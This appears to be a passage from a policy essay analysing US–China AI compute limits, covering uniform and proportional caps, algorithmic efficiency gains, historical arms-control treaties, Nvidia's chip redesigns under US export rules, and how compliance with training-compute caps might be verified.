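Suppose the two countries are choosing between a uniform ceiling of 10^25 FLOP and a proportional cut that halves the largest run in each. Under the ceiling, C is the same for both, so the ratio of their effective compute depends only on their methods. Under the cut, A's largest run can still be ten times as large as B's.

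| Methods | Uniform ceiling | Proportional cut |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Level | A leads 10× |
| B's are twice as good | B leads 2× | A leads 5× |
| A has unpublished methods three times as good | A leads 3× | A leads 30× |

The cut leaves every ratio unchanged, so B would need methods more than ten times as good as A's to overtake A. Under the ceiling, slightly better methods would be enough.

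Neither government can observe the other's a directly. American officials who believed their labs had much better methods could sign a uniform ceiling and expect to stay ahead, while Chinese officials who believed DeepSeek and Moonshot were more efficient could sign it and expect to take the lead. The side that was wrong might then want to leave the agreement. Chinese labs publish more of their methods, so the Americans have better information, and B's twofold lead would be hard to keep. But a ceiling would give Chinese labs a new reason for secrecy, because better methods would become the main way to get ahead.

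The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how many months of lead a compute advantage gives. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, and calculates that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling adds the same amount of time, each adds a little over three months. At that rate, B's twofold lead under the ceiling is about three months, A's threefold lead is about five months, and A's thirtyfold lead under the cut is about 16 months. The conversion is rough because IFP compared all the compute the labs can use, while the model compares single runs.

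The ceiling makes the countries equal only if B can reach it. If the parties set it at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, A's largest runs could be three times the size of B's until B got more chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 3,200 H100s running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days, or 800 for a year. Washington's November rule on rented chips requires a licence once a data centre abroad gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. A Chinese developer could almost reach a 10^25 ceiling in a year while staying below that threshold. With a ceiling this low, American export controls would do little to limit the size of Chinese training runs, though they would still limit how many experiments and agents China could run.

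### How fast a fixed cap erodes

Suppose a capability takes C₀ FLOP to reach today, the cap is L, and better methods divide the compute it needs by g each year. The capability fits under the cap after

t = ln(C₀ / L) / ln(g)

years. For a capability that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and a cap of 10^25, the required compute has to fall 50-fold. The table applies the range of published efficiency gains to this cap and to two lower limits. The lowest, 10^23 FLOP, is about what one server with eight H100s can do in a year.

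| Yearly gain | Years until it fits under 10^25 | Under 10^24 | Under 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.6 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| 6× | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 16× | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 60× | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Making the compute cap ten times stricter delays a given capability by about two years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but by only seven months if it rises sixtyfold each year.

The parties could lower the cap each year to keep up with better algorithms. Barnett considers this necessary in *The Closing Window*, but points out that developers would become able to train the same model on clusters too small to monitor. The parties would also have to guess how fast algorithms would improve. If they lowered the cap threefold a year and the real gain was sixfold, the 50-fold margin would be gone in less than six years. If the real gain was sixtyfold, it would last about 16 months.

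Improving algorithms erode a compute limit without favouring either country, as long as both have the same methods. But if A's efficiency rises fourfold a year and B's threefold, A reaches the old capability after 2.8 years and B after 3.6, about nine months later. A cap can therefore shift competition from chips to methods.

All four rates come from a period in which compute was growing quickly, and nobody knows whether they would continue under a cap. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and suggest that this growth may explain much of what looks like steady progress in methods. In a revised version of their paper, they can account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes that help more in larger runs: the transformer, and a better balance between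 model size and the amount of training text. The better balance made little difference in small runs but reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023.

At 2.1-fold a year, the capability in the example would take 5.3 years to fit under 10^25 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that for tiny training runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the period may have been only 20-fold. At that pace, the capability would take about 14 years to fit under the limit. This is an extreme case, since any cap now under discussion would allow runs many millions of times larger, but it shows how much the forecast depends on the size of the training run.

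Better data on recent models may not resolve this soon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to measure the gain directly. It starts from models that were at the frontier when they came out, finds later models that matched them with less compute, and fits a line if at least three qualify. But the starting models cover too narrow a range of sizes to show whether small and large runs improve at the same rate.

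The highest rates of algorithmic improvement would probably fall most under a cap that bound both countries. Those rates partly reflect gains by followers who learned from larger models, and a binding cap would stop labs from training larger ones. Automated research could raise the rate of improvement, because a lab that was not allowed to train anything bigger would have good reason to use its spare chips to find better methods.

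### What followers and leaders each gain

As algorithms improve, developers need less compute for a given level of performance, which helps followers reach levels the leader has already reached. Developers also get higher performance from a given amount of compute, which helps the leader reach new levels. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call these the access effect and the performance effect, respectively, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

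Both are large in practice. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In the two-country model without a treaty, if both countries' efficiency triples every year, B reaches A's present effective compute after 2.1 years. By then A's has also grown tenfold, so the ratio is still ten to one. Capabilities spread to B, but A is still the first to discover each new one.

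A freeze or a proportional cut preserves this pattern at a lower level of physical compute. A uniform ceiling on compute removes A's advantage in scale, so a new capability would appear in both countries at about the same time if their methods were equally good. A ceiling on performance would help B more, because A could hardly improve any further while cheaper training let B catch up. Pilz and colleagues describe the same effect in tasks with a natural maximum, such as reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s.

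The leader's head start also has some safety value. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the largest investors in compute, which gives those companies and their governments some time to prepare. For example, a company with a stronger model could find and repair software faults before others could exploit them with weaker models. A uniform ceiling would shorten that period. It would also not restrict developers in third countries, who could use the same 3,200 chips and eventually the same methods.

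How much of the gain reaches B depends on how methods spread. OpenAI published the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods still spread when employees change jobs, when someone leaks or steals them, or when another lab has the same idea. If B stole the methods behind A's threefold advantage, A's lead would shrink by a factor of three under either limit, from 3× to parity under the uniform ceiling and from 30× to 10× under the proportional cut. Stealing A's model weights would help B even more, since B would not have to do the training at all.

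ChinaTalk calls these advantages of following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. A Chinese lab can use distillation, choose methods that an American lab has already shown to work, or buy the same training tasks for much less a few months later. ChinaTalk accepts the usual estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind, and adds roughly two months because American labs use models internally before releasing them. It thinks the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs had no American advances to follow. IFP attributes about 6.5 months of catching up to distillation alone, though the evidence for this is thin.

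tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. If a large share of B's efficiency in the model (*a*) comes from copying A, a limit that slows A will also slow B, and past estimates of Chinese efficiency will be too high for a world with a binding cap.

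American labs are also trying to reduce the copying without a treaty. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. ChinaTalk doubts that the measures will work as well for programming, because customers can still see what an agent does to the code and run it to check the result.

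### More chips, more experiments

A cap on the size of each training run does not limit how many runs labs can do to search for better methods. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP, A's labs have a million H100-equivalents, and B's have a sixteenth of that. At 40% of peak speed, A could do more than 1,200 runs at the cap in a year and B about 80. A would not find 16 times as many useful ideas, because many of its experiments would repeat each other and its researchers could not follow up every result, but it could still test far more ideas than B at the largest size allowed.

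Physical compute therefore affects a as well as C, which the model leaves out. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, expects this connection to grow stronger. He puts the American advantage at nine to one, and argues that more compute means more experiments and, as agents take over research work, more AI researchers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the same process as a weakness of caps on model size or training FLOP. The country with more total compute could use it to run AI research assistants, which would find better methods and lead to better assistants. They suggest also limiting the total compute in a country's data centres, which would weaken this feedback.

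Barnett's 2025 paper on algorithmic innovation offers the best evidence on how much compute this search needs. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3. For each one, he used the original research to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then estimated how many would have fit under various limits on a researcher's compute.

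Even severe limits would have stopped only about half of the algorithmic innovations, whether they capped total operations (FLOP) at the amount used to train GPT-2 or hardware at eight H100s. The two caps would not have stopped all the same innovations. A quarter of the innovations took almost no FLOP to develop, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. One of these is ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory among many chips. Its developers tested it on hardware with the speed of about 50 H100s, so the hardware cap would have blocked that work, although the cap on operations would have allowed it.

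Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. He concludes the same about export controls, since China already has enough hardware for this kind of research. But his count of the compute used has errors in both directions. It leaves out failed experiments and much of the later testing at large scale, so the research took more compute than he recorded. He also assumes that researchers under a cap would have worked as they did without one, when they could have used less compute by choosing smaller models or stopping weak experiments earlier.

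A few innovations matter far more than the rest, so half of the innovations do not necessarily account for half of the progress. On a logarithmic scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gain they can explain to the transformer alone. Yet the original transformer experiments used little enough compute to stay under both of Barnett's caps.

Researchers needed larger experiments to learn how valuable the transformer was. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, it needed about an eighth as much compute as the older design to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. Some future methods may look useless in small tests and prove useful only in large ones. A cap would make these methods hard to find, and useless to anyone who did find them. Under a proportional cut, the country with the larger runs would get more out of such a method than its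 rival, even if both knew about it.

Among AI innovations that needed a measurable amount of compute to develop, the total compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Limiting research to those levels might noticeably slow progress, according to Barnett, although those levels would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

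Scarcity might also push researchers towards methods that need less compute, which would favour labs already used to working with little of it. Chinese labs are the obvious example, but the evidence that they have an advantage is weak. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) credits DeepSeek with matching the efficiency of its American competitors, but does not claim that it surpassed them. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk, sees little reason to expect labs with less compute to find better software faster. He thinks that, if anything, labs with more compute have the advantage because they can run more experiments.

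Recent shortages have slowed Chinese developers. After Washington tightened its rules in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Small labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot face a worse shortage, because they have no other business to pay for chips and must keep releasing models to attract investment. Scarcity seems to affect which methods a lab looks for more than how many it finds. A uniform ceiling would put American labs under the same pressure to economize, and they would have more chips to use in finding ways to do so.

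### Would a limit cost the United States its main advantage?

In Washington, the usual objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, according to Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in Global Times. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. IFP calls access to large numbers of advanced chips America's "main advantage" over China. It was arguing against chip exports, but the same premise suggests that a limit on compute would weaken the American position.

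The objection holds only if the limit binds the United States more tightly than China. A uniform ceiling would do this, as would a moratorium that only American companies observed. If both countries complied with a proportional cut, the ratio of their compute would not change. The objection also depends on American labs not having better methods to fall back on.

Even a limit on American companies alone might leave them ahead. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their compute on research and training that make models more capable. Their example company now spends 64%. If American labs have 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, both start at 64%, and only the Americans comply, the American advantage in compute for this work falls from 16× to 3.75×. On IFP's scale, that reduces a lead of 13 months to about six.

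Whether six months would be enough depends on how much China gains from distillation. If distillation always brought China 6.5 months closer, the American lead would be gone. But a follower has less to learn from a leader who is only slightly ahead. If distillation still closed half of the gap, as IFP estimates it does now, about three months would remain. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that such limits would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Parrack also thinks the United States has enough of a lead to slow down. He considers three ways this could go wrong: China might pool its chips while American companies could not, export controls might fail, or the United States might misjudge the gap and lose its lead by accident.

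### Would it lock in an American lead?

Chinese commentators have made nearly the opposite objection. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told Qi that American companies had watched Chinese models improve and wanted everyone else to slow down while they kept going. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, warned that such zero-sum thinking would split the global supply chain. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said more generally that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development.

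They were responding to Dario Amodei, who had called for the industry to slow down and for tighter chip controls and action against distillation. In the two-country model, chip controls hold down B's C and action against distillation holds down its a, so it was reasonable to see the package as a way to keep China behind. An agreement that applied the same ceiling to both countries would be a different proposal, which none of the three commentators discussed.

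A limit locks in the American lead if it fixes the ratio of American to Chinese compute and Chinese algorithms don't improve faster than American ones. Suppose China's algorithmic efficiency rose fourfold a year and America's threefold. Under a freeze, China would still need eight years to make up a tenfold gap in compute. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that Beijing will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He argues that Washington should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal in which the United States would give up throttling in exchange for pacing.

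China would also give up the chance that the ratio changes for other reasons. In October 2025, IFP estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if chip exports were banned and none were smuggled. If sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's newest chip, were allowed, the ratio would fall below 4, and in the most permissive case China would obtain slightly more than the United States. The drop from 31 to 4 is as large as the gain from two years of algorithmic efficiency tripling annually. A freeze would protect the American lead from both Chinese progress and a future president who sold more chips.

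### Would it bind either side for long?

Some researchers expect compute limits to stop working before either outcome matters much. Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research as well. Sara Hooker's criticism of fixed thresholds supports this view, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. It adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, so a developer could change what an existing model can do while staying far below a cap.

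This position depends on efficiency continuing to rise under the cap. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the past efficiency gain depended on larger runs, a cap would also slow the gains that weaken it. The starting margin matters just as much. If a dangerous model needs three times as much compute as the cap allows, the cap lasts a year when efficiency rises threefold annually and about three months when it rises sixtyfold. "A few months" is therefore plausible for a cap set just below the compute a dangerous model needs, but pessimistic for one with a 50-fold margin.

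A short-lived cap might be easier to sign, because neither country would be accepting its position permanently. But the parties would soon have to renegotiate, and the balance could have shifted by then. Aarne and Petrie expect a country that is falling behind to press early, while it still has military and economic leverage, for an agreement that preserves the balance of power. The leader would prefer to promise only that its AI will not threaten other countries' security, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents, so that it could keep improving its models. If China expected American labs to use their extra chips to gain a lead in algorithms, it would want a strict limit on total compute in the first agreement, when it would have the most leverage.

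## What happened when earlier rules limited one quantity?

Navies, nuclear powers and a chipmaker have all faced rules that limited one measure of power but not others. Each put more effort into what the rules did not limit, and the rule-makers eventually changed what they limited. The change took eight years for the naval treaties, nearly two decades for the nuclear ones and one year for the US chip export rules.

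### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships at a cost none of them wanted to keep paying. In February 1922, they joined France and Italy in signing the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* in Washington. It limited the total displacement, or weight, of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy could each have 175,000 tons. The five countries also agreed to build almost no new capital ships for ten years and to limit later ones to 35,000 tons each.

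The parties counted capital ships because most admirals expected them to decide a war at sea. A battleship also took about three years to build, in a shipyard that foreign observers could watch, so a country could hardly add one in secret. Weight was a rough measure of fighting power, since guns, armour and engines are all heavy. The parties still had to agree on how to weigh a ship, and they left out fuel so that a navy that had to cross an ocean would not use up part of its allowance carrying it.

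Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. The difference mattered because Japanese planners believed an attacking fleet had to be about one and a half times as strong as the defending fleet. At 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, and at 60% it would be 1.67 times as large. As compensation, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Hong Kong.

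Even at 60%, Japan had reasons to sign. It had begun the talks with a capital fleet 55% the size of America's and a GDP only 18% the size, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō saw that a mutual limit would also shrink the American fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. The "big navy" faction in Tokyo saw American industrial power as a reason to oppose a limit, because it considered war inevitable and wanted Japan to prepare as thoroughly as possible.

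The countries also disagreed about the starting point for the limits. The United States planned to scrap ships still under construction, but Japan insisted on keeping the new battleship Mutsu. Naval Gazing (2018) describes a compromise in which Japan kept Mutsu and scrapped more old ships, the United States completed two more battleships, and Britain got permission to build two. The compromise therefore allowed five modern battleships, including Mutsu.

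The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many a country could build. Most existing cruisers were much smaller, but all five signatories now ordered ships close to those limits as standard. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit cruiser numbers. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could operate across the Pacific. In 1929, Congress authorised 15 more large cruisers.

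Japan also found a gap in the definition of an aircraft carrier. The treaty capped each navy's total carrier tonnage but did not count carriers of 10,000 tons or less. In 1929 Japan began building the Ryūjō, a carrier planned at about 8,000 tons.

The London treaty of 1930, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the pause in battleship building through 1936. It also counted small aircraft carriers toward the carrier tonnage limits and set separate limits for heavy cruisers, with guns above 6.1 inches, and light cruisers, with smaller guns. Japan was allowed about 60% as much heavy cruiser tonnage as the United States and 70% as much light cruiser tonnage. France and Italy did not accept the cruiser limits. Japan and the United States then designed light cruisers with fifteen guns of about 6 inches, which were nearly as powerful as heavy cruisers.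 In 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the tonnage limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

Historians disagree about whether the treaties failed. Robert Kaufman, in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), argued that they helped leave the democracies too weak in the Pacific to deter Japan. Emily Goldman, in *Sunken Treaties* (1994), argued that the Washington agreement worked in the 1920s because the powers also settled political disputes over China and the Pacific, and that later conferences failed because the powers bargained mainly over ships.

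Goldman's view seems more accurate for the 1920s. The battleship race did stop, and saving money was a large part of the treaties' purpose. The treaties also can't fully explain American weakness, because Congress did not authorise a fleet of the permitted size until 1934. Kaufman's criticism is stronger on fortifications, since the promise not to build them made the Philippines harder to defend.

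### Launchers and warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) agreements in May 1972. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and launch tubes in submarines. The United States had 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The Soviet Union also got a higher ceiling for submarine tubes.

Launchers were the easiest to count because satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction. Satellite photographs could not show how many warheads were inside a missile, and Moscow would not accept inspectors. The United States was also ahead in fitting one missile with several warheads that could each hit a different target. American officials wanted to keep that lead, and Soviet officials did not want to lose the chance to catch up.

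The American programme shows how little the freeze restricted. The United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each. It also put Poseidon missiles, with about ten warheads each, into 496 submarine tubes whose earlier missiles could each attack only one target. These 1,046 launchers could then attack about 6,600 targets, up from 1,046. The Soviet Union began deploying similar missiles in the mid-1970s, and many of its missiles were larger, so they could eventually carry more warheads.

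American officials defended the unequal totals by pointing to the US lead in warheads and bombers, which the totals did not include. Senator Henry Jackson was not satisfied, and Congress asked that any future treaty give the two countries equal levels.

SALT II, signed in 1979, set an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, due to fall to 2,250. It also limited how many launchers could hold missiles with multiple warheads. Satellites still couldn't see inside a missile, so if a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both countries broadly observed its limits until President Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

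The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 finally limited warheads, to 6,000 on each side, and allowed inspectors to check missiles on site. Each side's total still depended partly on the counting rules. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could hold more than a dozen. This discount was meant to encourage both countries to rely on bombers, which are less suitable than missiles for a surprise attack because they take hours to reach their targets and can turn back. The New START treaty of 2010, which expired in February 2026, counted the actual warheads on each deployed missile but kept the rule of one per bomber.

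### A chip built to pass the test

The US chip rules began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports. BIS wanted to restrict China's use of advanced computing for weapons, military planning and surveillance. In her briefing on the rule, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022) said that the United States now sought "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

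A data-centre chip needed a licence if it met both of these conditions:

P ≥ 4,800 and B ≥ 600

P is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. B is the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, in gigabytes per second. BIS included B because training depends on fast links between chips. Kendler said BIS had drawn the measures narrowly to limit damage to ordinary trade, and the double test left out fast gaming cards that lacked fast links.

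The rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so a company could leave P as high as it liked if it reduced B below 600. Nvidia did this within weeks of the rule with the A800, a version of its A100. By March 2023 it had done the same with the H800, a version of its H100. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China’s export ban* (2023) reports that an industry source told Reuters the H800's links ran at about half the speed of the H100's.

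| Chip | P | B (gigabytes per second) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | About 5,000 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

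The H800's arithmetic score was more than three times the rule's threshold, but selling it to China was legal. Hetzner's *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (2023) reported that Nvidia had hundreds of millions of dollars of revenue at stake. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were among the chip's first users, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* says that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China, and that they performed nearly identically to the original chips in real AI work. DeepSeek later trained V3 on H800s.

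### One year to a new test

BIS concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable" training capability. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of link speed. It renamed P "total processing performance" (TPP) and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now fell under the strictest controls if

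TPP ≥ 4,800, or TPP ≥ 1,600 and density ≥ 5.92

The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 6, so it needs a licence even though it would take two of them to reach 4,800. If a designer spreads the same circuits over 800 square millimetres, the density falls to 3, but the chip costs more to make. BIS put chips like this in a lower tier, and exporters could sell them to China after notifying the government. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) notes that BIS had recognised the faults of its first thresholds and substantially changed them within a year.

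The new test covered the A800 and H800, but also the RTX 4090, a gaming card, as Nvidia (2023) told investors. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of about 2,370, just below the lower tier's threshold of 2,400 for chips of its density. The test did not measure memory speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 fast memory.

Rhodium Group had warned that a chipmaker selling just below the thresholds would have to consider the risk that BIS would change them again. The US temporarily restricted the H20 in 2025, which showed that the risk was real.

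### The rules in 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control chip sales almost worldwide under the AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted close allies and small orders. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

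The United States then relaxed its limits on direct sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from January, allows case-by-case approval of sales to China if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions. Chips above the old thresholds still need a licence, but BIS no longer presumes that it will refuse one for an H200. The TPP limit for case-by-case review is more than four times the 2022 threshold of 4,800. Unlike the 2023 test, the new rule also limits memory bandwidth.

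The January rule also limits shipments of a product to China to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If US customers received two million H200s, China could receive up to one million. This does not fix the ratio between the two countries' chip stocks, because American companies can also buy newer chips that China can't.

BIS wrote in 2023 that it was concerned about Chinese companies renting chips abroad, but it did not act until November 2026. By then, the Institute for Progress expected rented compute to make up a quarter of China's total at the end of 2026 and a third at the end of 2027, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

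The November rule bases its licence requirement on the total computing power that a data centre provides to Chinese companies, not on the power of each chip. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting its chips among them. Data centres that use their chips only for commercial recommendation systems are exempt if they report certain information. The rule also covers installed chips if an operator later rents them to Chinese companies, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

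The rule took effect on 19 November (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026) and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. It also requires licences for most chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

### What carries over to AI

A cap on the compute of each training run would resemble the limit on cruisers, which restricted the size of each ship but not the number. Navies built cruisers of the full 10,000 tons, and developers would probably train up to the cap too. They could then combine several models, as Moonshot did with nine teacher models for Kimi K3. A limit on chips in H100-equivalents would be closer to the launcher freeze, since each country could still get more from each unit it was allowed.

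The bomber rule suggests that negotiators can influence the direction of competition. A chip treaty could count each chip used for training as one and each chip that only runs existing models as half. Companies would then have a reason to shift towards uses that advance the frontier less. But this rule would be harder to verify, because a company could claim that chips used for training were only running existing models, whereas inspectors could easily tell a bomber from a missile.

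An AI treaty would also need to be revised much faster than SALT was. SALT II came seven years after SALT I. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a developer would need about 2,200 times less compute for the same result after seven years. BIS changed its chip test in one year, but it did not need China's consent. In a treaty, the country that benefited from an outdated measure could refuse to change it.

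One reason to be careful with the export rules as a precedent is that China never agreed to them. Chinese companies had no commitment to respect the rules' purpose, and Nvidia's redesigned chips were legal. A government that signs a treaty has more reason to restrain its own companies, because if it cheats, the other side could stop complying too. The cruiser race suggests that this helps only to a degree, since the governments that exploited the gaps in the Washington treaty had written it themselves.

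Disputes over ratios would probably be harder to settle than they were in 1922. Japanese planners had a rule of thumb, whether or not it was correct, for how large a fleet they needed. Nobody has a comparable rule for chips, so neither government could say with much confidence that the follower would be safe if outnumbered 5 to 1 but not 7 to 1.

Ships and silos were also easier to watch than AI. Even so, several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than a tenth, because foreign observers could count ships but not weigh them. Similarly, satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. An operator can also move chips from inference to training far more quickly than a shipyard can convert one kind of warship into another.

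Shipbuilding was slow, so the naval powers had time to react when the treaty ended. Japan had to give two years' notice, and a new battleship took even longer to build. By contrast, a country that left an agreement capping training runs at 10^25 FLOP could exceed the cap in about 90 days with a few thousand H100s. It could prepare the data and code before leaving.

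## Which limits could be verified and combined?

Neither government would trust the other's word for long, so a limit is useful only if outsiders can check it. Inspectors can count chips because they are physical objects made in a few factories. Training leaves records, though a developer could falsify them. Performance tests can miss abilities that a developer wants to hide, and most dangerous deployment looks much like harmless deployment.

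### What an inspector could see

New AI chips are fairly easy to track. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Inspectors at those sites could register each chip and track it to a data centre. China's own factories would need inspectors too.

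Chips already in use are harder to find, particularly smuggled ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Once inspectors know about a site, they can count its chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart believe countries could start such inspections immediately if they let inspectors in.

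A chip could also help prove where it is. Servers in known places would send it signals and time the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km away. The chip would identify itself with a secret key, so the method would fail if someone extracted the key. Scher and Thiergart expect chips would need better security before governments could rely on this.

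To check training compute, inspectors have to find out what the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into confirming that declared work was what the operator claimed and confirming that no work went undeclared. The operator would record every job, and inspectors would rerun a sample on computers that both countries trusted. Inspectors would then add up the chip time used by the declared jobs to see whether enough was left for a forbidden training run.

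The accuracy inspectors need depends on the cap. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If inspectors can account for 95% of that, the remaining 5% is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too little for a run of 10^25 FLOP but enough for six runs of 10^24. To rule out even one run of 10^24, they would have to account for more than 99%.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to gather evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it is 87.5%.

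The technical methods would reveal the most, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade them until researchers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal group.

These methods are also meant for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. A run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 3,200 H100s for 90 days, is just large enough. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes only about 320 over the same period, so a stricter cap would be harder to verify as well as to negotiate.

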